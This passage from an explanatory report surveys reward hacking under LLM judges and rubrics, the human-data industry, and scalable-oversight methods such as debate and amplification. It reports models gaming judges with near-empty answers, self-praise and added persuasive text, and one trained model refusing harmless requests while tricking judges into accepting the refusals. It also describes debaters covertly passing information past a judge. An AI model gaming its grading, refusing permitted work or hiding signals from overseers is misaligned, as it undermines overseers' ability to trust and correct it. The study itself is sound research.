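where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The smaller of the two sets the limit. To double the gain, a developer has to make log M four times as large and raise K to match. Starting from 1,000 comparisons, this takes 1,000⁴, or a trillion. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, whose labels came from the same large reward model that measured true quality. Real AI labels have biases, and collecting more of them would only teach the reward model those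 biases more precisely.

Training directly on pairs of answers, as the Tulu 3 team did, doesn't avoid over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 follow-up to Gao and colleagues' work, reports a similar curve without a separate reward model, and the problem persisted after correcting for length.

### Judges and rubrics as training targets

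Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, the company behind *Rubrics as Rewards*, found the same rise and fall with an LLM judge. For *Rubric Dropout*, they trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The scores from both judges rose at first. Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell to about 28%, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the score Claude gave fell by about 22 points from its peak.

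Claude makes mistakes too, but a constant bias could not make its score fall while the other judge's rose. Developers don't train with Claude, the better judge, because it cost about 20 times as much as the other one and training requires a grade for every answer.

Models can exploit gaps in the rubric as well as a weak judge's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also from Scale AI, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two. To measure the judge's mistakes, they took the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met and calculated the share that a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini judging medical answers, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. The judge often gave full credit to answers that met only half of a requirement, or that mentioned the right topic without making the right claim. With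 the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

A stronger judge helped much less with gaps in the rubrics. The researchers compared a model before and after the stronger judge trained it on medical questions. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, the same panel preferred the earlier version on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained version's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

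About 90% of the weight in these rubrics was for things an answer should include, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. Listing what a good medical answer should mention is easier than foreseeing every way it might mislead. The panel can also be wrong, and the researchers trained each version only once. But length bias probably doesn't explain the panel's preference for the original model, because judges usually favor longer answers and training had made the answers much longer.

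*OPD Before RL*, a 2026 study of rubric training, describes models that learned to earn credit by claiming their answers were correct. In one training run, the judge eventually gave full marks to all eight answers for 41.2% of prompts. GRPO learns from differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so it could learn nothing from the rubric on those prompts, even if some answers were much better than others.

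Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a cruder exploit when one of their training runs collapsed. The model's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, and the judge was marking them correct. The researchers then tested many judges with near-empty answers, such as a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. These judges were given the correct answer and only had to check whether the response matched it. On questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted the near-empty answers 66% of the time on average, GPT-4o 10% and Claude 4 less than 1%. Larger judges were often easier to fool than medium-sized ones.

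### From bias to exploit

Biases of the same size can differ in how easily a model exploits them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding known biases to a judge. They trained a small model on rubric scores, with a bonus of 0.5 for any answer that had a chosen feature. The feature was either certain words, a particular format, a phrase of blessing, or praise for the answer itself. Because the researchers had added the bonus themselves, they could remove it to recover the judge's original score.

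Each bias was tested on two sets of questions. The model learned to exploit it in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. In the other two runs it never did, probably because it produced the feature too rarely to discover the bonus.

How soon the model exploited a bias depended partly on whether the favored feature accompanied good answers early in training. The researchers measured this with an odds ratio, which divides the odds that a good answer has the feature by the odds that a poor one does. On instruction-following tasks, the ratio was 1.09 for the favored words, and the model was exploiting them by step 116. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53, and exploitation took until step 478. This suggests that models will find a natural bias sooner if the favored feature tends to accompany good work. Length is a likely example, because thorough answers tend to be longer.

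On medical questions, ordinary rubric training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1.

Long answers and self-praise don't raise a model's score on automatic tests, but models can exploit these tests too. If a unit test checks three inputs, a program can pass by storing the three expected outputs. The test may correctly grade almost every genuine attempt at the problem, and so appear very accurate on a fixed sample of programs, but training rewards the model whenever it happens to find a wrong program that passes.

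Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, now considers this kind of behaviour very dangerous. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The experiments here support the point about grading, although mostly with small models and cheap judges. They don't show how likely a takeover is, which also depends on what more capable models would do if they learned to game their grading.

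### What the remedies achieve

Google's RLAIF study asked the judge about each pair in both orders, which exposes position bias but doubles the number of queries. Zarei and colleagues also let judges declare a tie and had them consider each criterion before choosing. Together, these two changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

But a consistent judge can still be wrong. *Will the Judge Flip?*, a 2026 study, compared four judges' verdicts with reference answers. The judges were right on 47% to 51% of pairs where the order of the answers changed their choice, about as good as guessing. Where the order made no difference, they were right on only 60% to 69%.

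Preference leakage can also be reduced. Li and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favored models trained on its outputs than it wrongly favored their rivals. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate calibration set cut this difference from 17.8 to 7.3, while changing the prompt did not help.

Using several judges should make exploitation harder if they make different mistakes, but not if they share a weakness. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation. However, Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak and strong judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, although the weak judge made about seven times as many. Taking a majority vote among repeated verdicts did not reliably protect judges from near-empty answers, and sometimes made the problem worse.

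Adversarial training works well against an exploit, but only after someone has noticed it. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model answers, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled them all as wrong. They added these to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained new judges on the combined set. On the multi-subject questions, the new judges accepted at most about 0.1% of near-empty answers on average. The smaller judge still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers. The method also worked against near-empty answers that were not in the training set.

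Yang and colleagues tried to make exploits harder to learn by dropping a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that the model couldn't rely on the same easy criterion every time. On science questions, this raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%. The score still fell by 16 points from its peak, compared with about 22 without the change. Overlapping criteria weaken the protection. If two criteria state the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only a quarter of the time, so the researchers also tested dropping similar criteria together.

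A developer could instead stop training when the panel's score peaks. Mahmoud and colleagues found a sign of this peak that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers given the rubric, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities should move closer together as the model learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, the probabilities stopped converging within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training score showed no sign of the peak.

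Reasoning judges, which work through an answer at length before grading it, seemed harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate the grades of GPT-OSS-120B. They then used these judges to train other models, and used GPT-OSS-120B to grade the results. Every model trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually became over-optimised, and larger judges only delayed this. But the scores of models trained with the main reasoning judges kept rising, even when GPT-OSS-120B did the grading.

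The researchers then read the answers and found that one of the models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse harmless requests and add text that led judges to accept the refusal as right. It did this consistently in the roughly 100 answers they read. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. In a public benchmark's creative writing test, GPT-4.1 preferred the model's output to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which put the model ahead of Gemini 2.5. Rewriting GPT-OSS-120B's instructions to include a warning about the trick did not help.

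No one could have predicted this from the judges' agreement scores. On a fixed set of answers, the largest non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 for agreement with GPT-OSS-120B, slightly above the small reasoning judge's 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement. Developers therefore need to test a judge by training a model against it and having someone look at what that model writes. An independent critic may also help, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found a benefit in only three of five pairings, those where the critic could assess answers better than the judge.

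### What an audit can catch

Fresh human audits work very well for exploits that anyone can recognise, such as a model refusing a request for an essay. If an exploit appears in 3% of a model's answers, a random sample of 100 will include at least one case 95% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). But the auditor also has to recognise it. If they recognise only one case in ten, the chance of catching the exploit falls to 26%, and if they never recognise it, a larger sample won't help.

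Training can also make exploits harder to recognise. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people accepted more of the model's wrong answers after RLHF, so human auditors working under the same time limit would have concluded that the model was improving.

Companies can use an exploitable judge successfully on ordinary tasks because their staff or customers will notice when answers get worse, and the company can then stop the training or repair the judge. The judge's success therefore depends partly on people who can tell good work from bad. Companies lose this protection on work that nobody can assess. The judge may also be less reliable on such work, since judges seem to rely more on superficial features when they can't tell which answer is better. A good record on customer-service replies is thus weak evidence about how the same judge would handle research plans.

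Some checks on a judge don't require a known answer. If a judge changes its verdict when two research plans are shown in the opposite order, at least one of the verdicts is unreliable, however hard the plans are to evaluate. A judge that passes this check can still be wrong.

Researchers can also create difficult questions with known answers by planting faults. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published machine learning papers and had a model make a copy of each with one serious methodological flaw. The typical change affected only 2% of the text. Judges saw each pair in both orders and had to choose the sounder design both times, which would happen 25% of the time by guessing. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of pairs. The older Opus 4.6 succeeded on 43%, but it was right about 66% of the time when each order counted separately, so its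 choice depended on the order for nearly half of the pairs.

The scores probably make judges look somewhat worse than they are, because the researchers had removed pairs that models found easy, and a human check suggested that about 14% of the remaining pairs were invalid. The mistakes are still worrying, because judges tended to choose flawed designs that looked more specific, transparent or conventional. A research model trained against such a judge could learn to make flawed experiments look rigorous.

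Planting faults is probably the best available way to audit a judge on work this difficult, but it tests only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. A model trained against the judge can produce other kinds, and will be rewarded for any that the judge misses.

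## Paid human experts alongside automated feedback

Planting a convincing fault in an experiment or writing a good rubric takes someone who understands the work involved. AI developers find many of these people through outside companies that sell training data. These companies have grown very fast as AI feedback has spread, which suggests that it isn't simply replacing human judgment.

### The size of the business

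Scale AI and Surge AI supplied much of the human feedback for early chatbots. Vinn and Hu (2025) reported for Reuters that Surge took in over $1 billion in 2024 and Scale $870 million, and that Scale had since been losing customers. A newer company, Mercor, has grown faster than either. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of a feature from The Verge and New York magazine, describes how three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 as a hiring platform. They changed direction because so many AI developers were asking for professionals who could produce training data.

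| Company | Revenue | Valuation | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | over $1 billion in 2024; $1.4 billion in 2025 (unconfirmed) | at least $25 billion, in 2025 talks | about 50,000 contractors |
| Scale AI | $870 million in 2024 | $13.8 billion, around early 2025 | – |
| Mercor | $614 million in the first half of 2026 | $20 billion, November 2026 | 5 million in its network (company claim) |
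| Snorkel AI | over $350 million, annualised, in September 2026 | $3.5 billion, September 2026 | tens of thousands of experts |

The only source for Surge's 2025 revenue is Moreau (2026), *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*. The information on its workforce comes from the research firm Sacra. Deutscher (2026), *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*, covers Snorkel's funding.

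Mercor's own revenue claim needs some care because it extrapolates from a single month. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, cites co-founder Brendan Foody as saying that annualised revenue had passed $2 billion in June, which is twelve times that month's sales of about $167 million. The Information obtained a financial document with the $614 million figure for the whole half-year, which averages $102 million a month. According to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of that report, 91% of the revenue came from companies that build foundation models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Mercor paid about two thirds of its revenue to contractors.

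In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) also claims more than five million experts. But Mercor has separately said that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, or 0.6% of that number. Two thirds of $614 million, spread over 26 weeks and 30,000 people, is roughly $525 per person per week. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, reports that such platforms offer specialists $100 an hour or more. If that rate were typical, people would be working about five hours a week, but it is more likely that many earn much less per hour.

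### From comparing answers to setting the standard

In 2022 a crowdworker usually read two replies and picked the better one. *Feeding the machine* points out that this became harder as chatbots improved, because judging medical advice, for example, takes medical training. Workers on Scale's platform Outlier also labelled data, drafted test prompts and, according to Nieman Lab, graded the factual accuracy and grammar of models' answers.

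The feature on Mercor follows a worker called Katya, who had lost a job in content marketing to AI. On Katya's first project, several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Nobody told Katya whose model the work was for, and the project stopped without warning after two days.

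Experts also help build simulated workplaces for AI agents. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) compares these to flight simulators, with agents practising on copies of programs such as Excel and Slack. Software engineers can recreate the programs, but someone who knows the job has to decide what the agent should do in them and how to score it.

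Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test built from 50 simulated tax cases and 1,789 files, shows why this takes experience. In one case, a client called Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether selling in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. To keep up to $250,000 of the gain free of tax, she must have lived there for two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly told her that both dates met this requirement, but didn't mention that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027, which could cost her a lot if the sale fell through and she had to start again. A rubric that only covered Anna's question would give the agent full marks, so the rubric writer has to know that a good tax adviser would mention the deadline.

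The older kind of work continues. Katya's next assignment was to check whether a chatbot followed instructions and used a suitable tone in conversations with real users. Developers can also use grades like these to audit an LLM judge.

### What two hours of an expert's time can buy

Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour and spends two hours on a rubric. A judge then applies it to 10,000 answers at one cent each. The rubric costs $200 and the judging $100, so each graded answer costs three cents. Grading every answer by hand, at five minutes each, would take the expert 833 hours and cost about $83,000.

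Cheap judging also makes it worthwhile to hire a better expert. Suppose one charges twice as much but thinks of a criterion that catches a serious error in 200 of the 10,000 answers. Hiring that expert to write the rubric costs an extra $200, or $1 per error caught, while hiring them to grade by hand costs about $83,000 extra, or more than $400 per error. But a rubric also multiplies the expert's mistakes. If it leaves out Anna's deadline, training can reward 10,000 answers that leave it out too.

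These numbers are favourable to the rubric. In the Scale AI experiments, the model wrote 16 answers to a question at a time, so a developer would have to return to the same question 625 times to use a rubric on 10,000 answers. If training returned to it only ten times, there would be 160 answers and the expert would cost $1.25 per answer, still much less than the $8.33 for grading one by hand. Checking the judge by having the expert grade 60 of the answers takes five hours and costs another $500, more than the rubric, although one audit might cover a judge's work on many similar rubrics.

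A reward model also multiplies human effort, but a single comparison has very little influence on it. A rubric sets the standard for its whole task, so the quality of each piece of expert work matters more when experts write rubrics.

Experts won't necessarily get more work overall. A developer who wants only these 10,000 grades now needs two hours of an expert's time instead of 833. Total demand for experts rises only if developers respond to cheaper grading by training on many more tasks, or on tasks they would not have attempted before.

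### Why spending on people has grown

There are at least three plausible explanations for the growth, and they predict somewhat different things.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Automated feedback cannot replace experts on hard tasks | Demand falls for generalists and rises for specialists, especially in fields without automatic checks |
| Cheap grading makes each expert-written rubric more valuable | Experts move from grading answers to writing tasks and standards, including in fields with automatic checks |
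| Developers are simply doing more training | Demand rises for all kinds of workers, roughly in step with the rest of the training budget |

Pay gives some evidence of a split between generalists and specialists. Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* summarises a Business Insider report that Mercor ended a labelling project for Meta which had employed over 5,000 people at its peak. Mercor offered them similar work at $16 an hour, $5 less than before. Mercor called the information inaccurate but would not say how. Specialists can earn six times as much. But this is one project, and labellers have long earned less than lawyers. Pay and hours for the same work over several years would be much better evidence.

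Mercor was also still looking for generalists at the end of November 2026. *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026) quotes an invitation to join Mercor's "Generalist Expert talent network", whose members write prompts and reference answers and grade models on general reasoning. Horgan is a science journalist with several books, so "generalist" here may mean an accomplished person without one narrow specialty, but demand for such people has not collapsed.

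The evidence from programming fits less well with the view that experts are needed mainly where automation fails. Programs can check code more easily than almost any other professional work. Yet 中财网's *AI训练数据需求井喷 Snorkel AI估值3倍飙升至35亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on Snorkel, describes programming data as the kind Snorkel's customers want most. This fits the leverage explanation, because someone who writes a good programming task and its tests can supply a training signal for any number of attempts. Another possible explanation is that coding agents sell well and developers are spending more on them.

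Snorkel's process also fits leverage. Its experts design scenarios and scoring standards, while AI models do much of the quality checking. The company sells finished data rather than hours of labour, which reportedly lets it pay experts more without hurting its margins. Mercor's gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs, mostly contractors' pay) rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company forecasts 56% by 2030. If the forecast is right, contractors' pay will be a shrinking share of what customers spend, even if the total keeps growing. But higher margins could also come from raising prices or paying contractors less, as in the Meta project.

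The market as a whole has almost certainly grown. Mercor took some customers from competitors, but its sales in the first half of 2026 were running at $1.2 billion a year, and capturing all of Scale's 2024 business would explain only $870 million of that. New buyers are also arriving. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor intends to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win more such customers.

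To find out whether developers are merely buying more of everything, we would need to know what share of their training budgets goes to people. If spending on computing power grew tenfold while spending on human data doubled, people would be getting more money but a much smaller share of the budget. We can't tell from the data companies' revenue whether this has happened or people's share has stayed the same.

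The three explanations are probably all partly right. More training explains much of the rise in spending, but on its own it would have led to more of the old comparisons. Leverage helps explain why experts now write standards. Neither explains why developers don't have models write the standards, which would be even cheaper. One reason may be that good answers are scarce. In the HealthBench experiment, model-written rubrics beat human-written ones only when the model had a reference answer to work from, and Katya's project had people write a good answer first.

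Foody argues that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the sales figures so far are consistent with his claim. They don't show that the demand will last once models can write good reference answers themselves.

### Experts as the upper limit

Companies like Mercor find people who can judge a task correctly when given enough time. The growth of these companies is good evidence that developers think expert judgment is worth buying, and that they can use it in training at a scale that experts could never match by grading by hand. It also weakens the complaint that industry has adopted only the cheap parts of supervision, because some of this work is expensive and developers pay for it because cheap feedback was not good enough.

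Revenue doesn't measure how well the resulting supervision works. The experiments on rubric training showed that a model can satisfy a rubric's criteria while its answers become less accurate. But as long as experts can judge the work, a developer can hire more of them to look for this problem.

Developers can't buy reliable reference answers for work that is too difficult for the best experts. This limit may not affect what they buy for some time, because so much ordinary work remains. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that only 208 of 923 American occupations have a task covered by at least five questions in the AI benchmarks it examined. The figure is 29 of 36 in computing and mathematics, but 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor sells such tests, and the map doesn't count private training data. Even so, the industry could keep growing for years by moving from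 one profession to the next, whether or not anyone learns to supervise work that is too difficult for any human expert.

Combining experts can extend the limit somewhat. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider questions that cut across specialties, so that no single person can identify the right answer. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can still say that it isn't heart disease. For each multiple-choice question, their method picks one option at random and asks a specialist in that field whether it is correct. When the specialist says no, the researchers record whether the AI system avoided that option. They can then estimate the system's accuracy as

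A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

where K is the number of options and q is the share of these questions on which the system avoided the rejected option. With four options and q = 0.9, the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%. The correction is necessary because a wrong answer has a two-in-three chance of avoiding the rejected option by luck. At that accuracy, the method needs nearly four times as many labels as ordinary grading for an equally precise estimate.

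This lets a developer evaluate a system on questions that no individual expert could answer, and the researchers also used the estimates to improve AI agents. But somebody must be able to reject each wrong option. If the developer asked all four specialists about the same question, their combined answers would reveal the right one, so the method can't answer questions that are beyond experts as a group. It also needs a list of possible answers that includes the right one. Nobody can write that list for a new scientific theory or a plan to make an AI system safe.

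## Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling

In 2018, safety researchers proposed three methods for overseeing work that no expert can judge: debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling. Each uses AI systems to break a judgment that people can't make into smaller ones that they can. Researchers have since worked on debate much more than on the other two.

### How a dispute narrows

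Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei devised debate at OpenAI. Two AI systems take opposite sides of a question in front of a judge who knows less than either of them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a software change that is too large and complex for the judge to review in full:

1. One system, the coder, writes the change. The other, the reviewer, objects that a particular function returns the wrong value for a particular input.
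2. The coder traces the function through that input step by step and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer picks out one step of the trace, where the function calls a library of ready-made code, and says that the library doesn't behave as the coder claims.
4. The coder points to the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer answers that the company runs a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.
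6. The judge looks up which version the company runs, and the debater who was right about it wins.

The judge has settled a dispute about a very large program by checking one fact. During training the winner gets the reward, so a coder that writes faulty code should lose to any reviewer that can find the fault, and a reviewer that invents faults should lose to a coder that can defend its work. A critic model, by contrast, stops after the first objection and leaves a person to check whether the objection is correct.

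### What a limited judge could settle in theory

The 2018 paper on debate treats the judge as a computer limited to polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it can take grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Such a judge can often check solutions to hard problems that it can't solve itself. For example, it can easily check whether proposed values satisfy a long list of logical conditions, even though finding such values may take it far too long.

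Debate extends this kind of checking to claims that have to survive every possible reply. The proposer's answer is right if

there is an argument p₁ such that for every reply r₁ there is an argument p₂ such that for every reply r₂ ... the judge accepts the answer.

Board games have the same structure. Suppose White claims a forced win within ten moves by each side, and each player always has 30 moves to choose from. There are 30²⁰ possible continuations, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹. A judge who knows only the rules can't search them all, but can watch two perfect players play one and see who wins.

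If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the problem, a judge can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Theorists believe that many of these problems are far beyond a polynomial-time computer working alone.

The 2018 theorem depends on both debaters playing perfectly. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that it guarantees that a winning strategy exists, but not that training will find it. They also think advanced AI is more likely to surpass people mainly by learning facts about the world that people haven't than by solving harder computational problems. The theorem doesn't address an advantage in knowledge.

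### Arguments too tangled to refute

Experiments with people exposed a more immediate problem. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving describes how Beth Barnes, whom he had hired at OpenAI, had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes fixed several flaws in the rules but got stuck on the last one. A dishonest debater could win with a long, plausible argument that contained a mistake neither side could locate. The honest debater could only say that there must be an error. The dishonest debater would reply that an opponent who knew the subject should be able to point to it.

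Suppose the argument has 100 steps and one is false. If an honest debater can't tell which step is false, a random guess has a 1% chance of finding it. The judge can't side with whoever suspects a mistake, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a correct argument. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Irving expects it could also affect amplification and Constitutional AI if developers push them beyond what people can reliably supervise.

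A 2024 protocol called doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. In the software example, the coder would have to document all the code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. That gives up much of the benefit of narrowing the dispute.

Prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2025, keeps the narrowing but changes who has to find the flaw:

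1. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover chooses a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge.

If a tangled argument contains an error that neither side can locate, the estimator can give the argument's subclaims low probabilities. The prover can't show that any particular probability is wrong, so the estimator wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power than the prover.

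However, some correct arguments now lose as well. Suppose a claim holds only if all of 100 subclaims are true, and a cautious estimator gives each of them a 99% chance. If the possible errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is only 37%. To win, the prover must split the claim so that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. The researchers call such an argument stable. In code review, it might mean supplying many overlapping tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them. If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. Rejecting some true claims is reasonable if safety is the aim, but it limits the method's uses.

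The original proof had an error, which came from defining stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found the error and corrected the theorem.

### How few claims a judge has to check

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, have since found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits a claim into subclaims. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors or chooses a subclaim to dispute.

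In their example, the claim is that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept it if most published papers on the subject support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers really support it, so Alice must be wrong about at least one sixth of all the papers. Bob picks a paper at random from Alice's two thirds, and his chance of catching a false one is

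(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

With ten independent picks, the chance rises to 94%. But if Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, being wrong about just one would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol instead lets Bob win by showing that such a small error would overturn Alice's argument.

The researchers measure the sensitivity of an argument with a number ρ, which is 4 in the example with two thirds. If the debate goes through d levels of subclaims, Bob has at least a 1 in ρᵈ chance of catching a lie in each run. For three levels and ρ = 4, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs are enough to catch a lie 95% of the time. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, checking the whole argument would mean judging 970,299 subclaims at the lowest level.

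In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover–estimator debate the estimator's winning strategy may depend on the prover's. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. To handle more kinds of problem, researchers would have to make assumptions about how people reach their judgments.

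### Mistaken judges and selective debaters

These guarantees assume that the judge answers the simple questions correctly. Lechner and colleagues studied debaters that have to learn what is true from a judge whose verdicts are sometimes wrong. They constructed problems in which a learner would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts raise the number to at least the order of d × k. With d = 10 and 20 wrong verdicts, the learner would make around 200 mistakes, give or take a constant factor. A system learning from ordinary labels with 20 errors would make about 20 mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly than the number of errors.

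They also found problems that two cooperating debaters can learn to solve after a fixed number of mistakes, but that two opposing debaters can never learn to solve. These worst cases show that a game in which honesty wins can still be a poor way to teach a model the truth, though typical training may go much better.

Even when the verdict is correct, the debaters can influence the judge in other ways. In a debate about whether a drug works, for example, one system could win using only true claims, but choose them so that the judge also comes to distrust the drug's maker. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse a similar strategy in which a debater slightly shades its estimates in every round to pass on information unrelated to the question. Small biases don't affect who wins. The amount of information conveyed grows with the square of the bias and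 in proportion to the number of rounds, up to a limit, so a debater who halves the bias needs about four times as many rounds to convey the same amount. They suggest having the other debater look for discrepancies that persist over several rounds, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

Amplification and recursive reward modelling need no opponent. An invented example shows how they differ. A town council official has to decide whether a flood barrier is worth building but doesn't know enough to judge.

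With amplification, the official breaks the question into parts. A model estimates that a serious flood has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost £40 million, and that the barrier would cost £30 million to build and maintain for 50 years. The official multiplies 2% by £40 million to get an average loss of £800,000 a year, or £40 million over 50 years, and concludes that the barrier is worth building. The developers then train the model to reach this kind of conclusion in one step. In the next round, the official can ask the improved model about each of ten towns along the river and combine the answers into a plan for the whole valley. After each round, the model can do alone what previously took a person and several copies of the model.

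Errors can also accumulate. If the plan relies on ten answers and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 60%, and the next model will learn any mistakes. The method also assumes that somebody knows how to break the question up. An official who didn't think to ask whether the barrier would push the water into the next town would get a precise answer that left this out.

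Recursive reward modelling instead splits the judging into smaller tasks. Suppose a model writes two versions of the plan for the valley, and the official has to choose the better one. The developers first train one helper model to predict flood levels, which people can score on past floods, and another to find missing costs, which accountants can check on finished projects. The official uses both helpers to compare the plans, and the developers use the comparisons to train the planner by ordinary RLHF. Once people trust the planner, it can help them judge something larger, such as a national flood policy. A critic model that helps a rater is one level of this process.

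Amplification and recursive reward modelling depend on every level being trustworthy, so Krueger's objection that the chain has no safe starting point applies to both. Debate tries to reduce this dependence by giving one system a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

### Experiments with debate

In early trials in 2022, people debated questions about stories, but the debates didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. The best-known positive result came in 2024, when Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate such questions before judges who couldn't see the story. Models acting as judges chose the right answer 76% of the time when they read a debate, compared with 48% without one. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%. But the debaters could quote from the story, so the judges may have benefited mostly from seeing relevant passages.

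Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this later that year on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. In many of these tasks the judge could see the whole problem, and its only disadvantage was being a weaker model. The benefits were smaller and less consistent. This matters because a person supervising a much more capable system may have all the documents and still not understand them.

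In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues studied whether debate would provide a better reward signal than consultancy for training a model stronger than the judge. In consultancy, a model defends its own answer and nobody replies. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, all with known solutions. They gave the judge one F1 score for identifying right answers and another for identifying wrong ones. Each score is high only if the judge identifies most answers of that kind and is usually correct when it labels an answer that way. The last column shows the change in the average of the two scores, in percentage points.

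| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves | Judge solves | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

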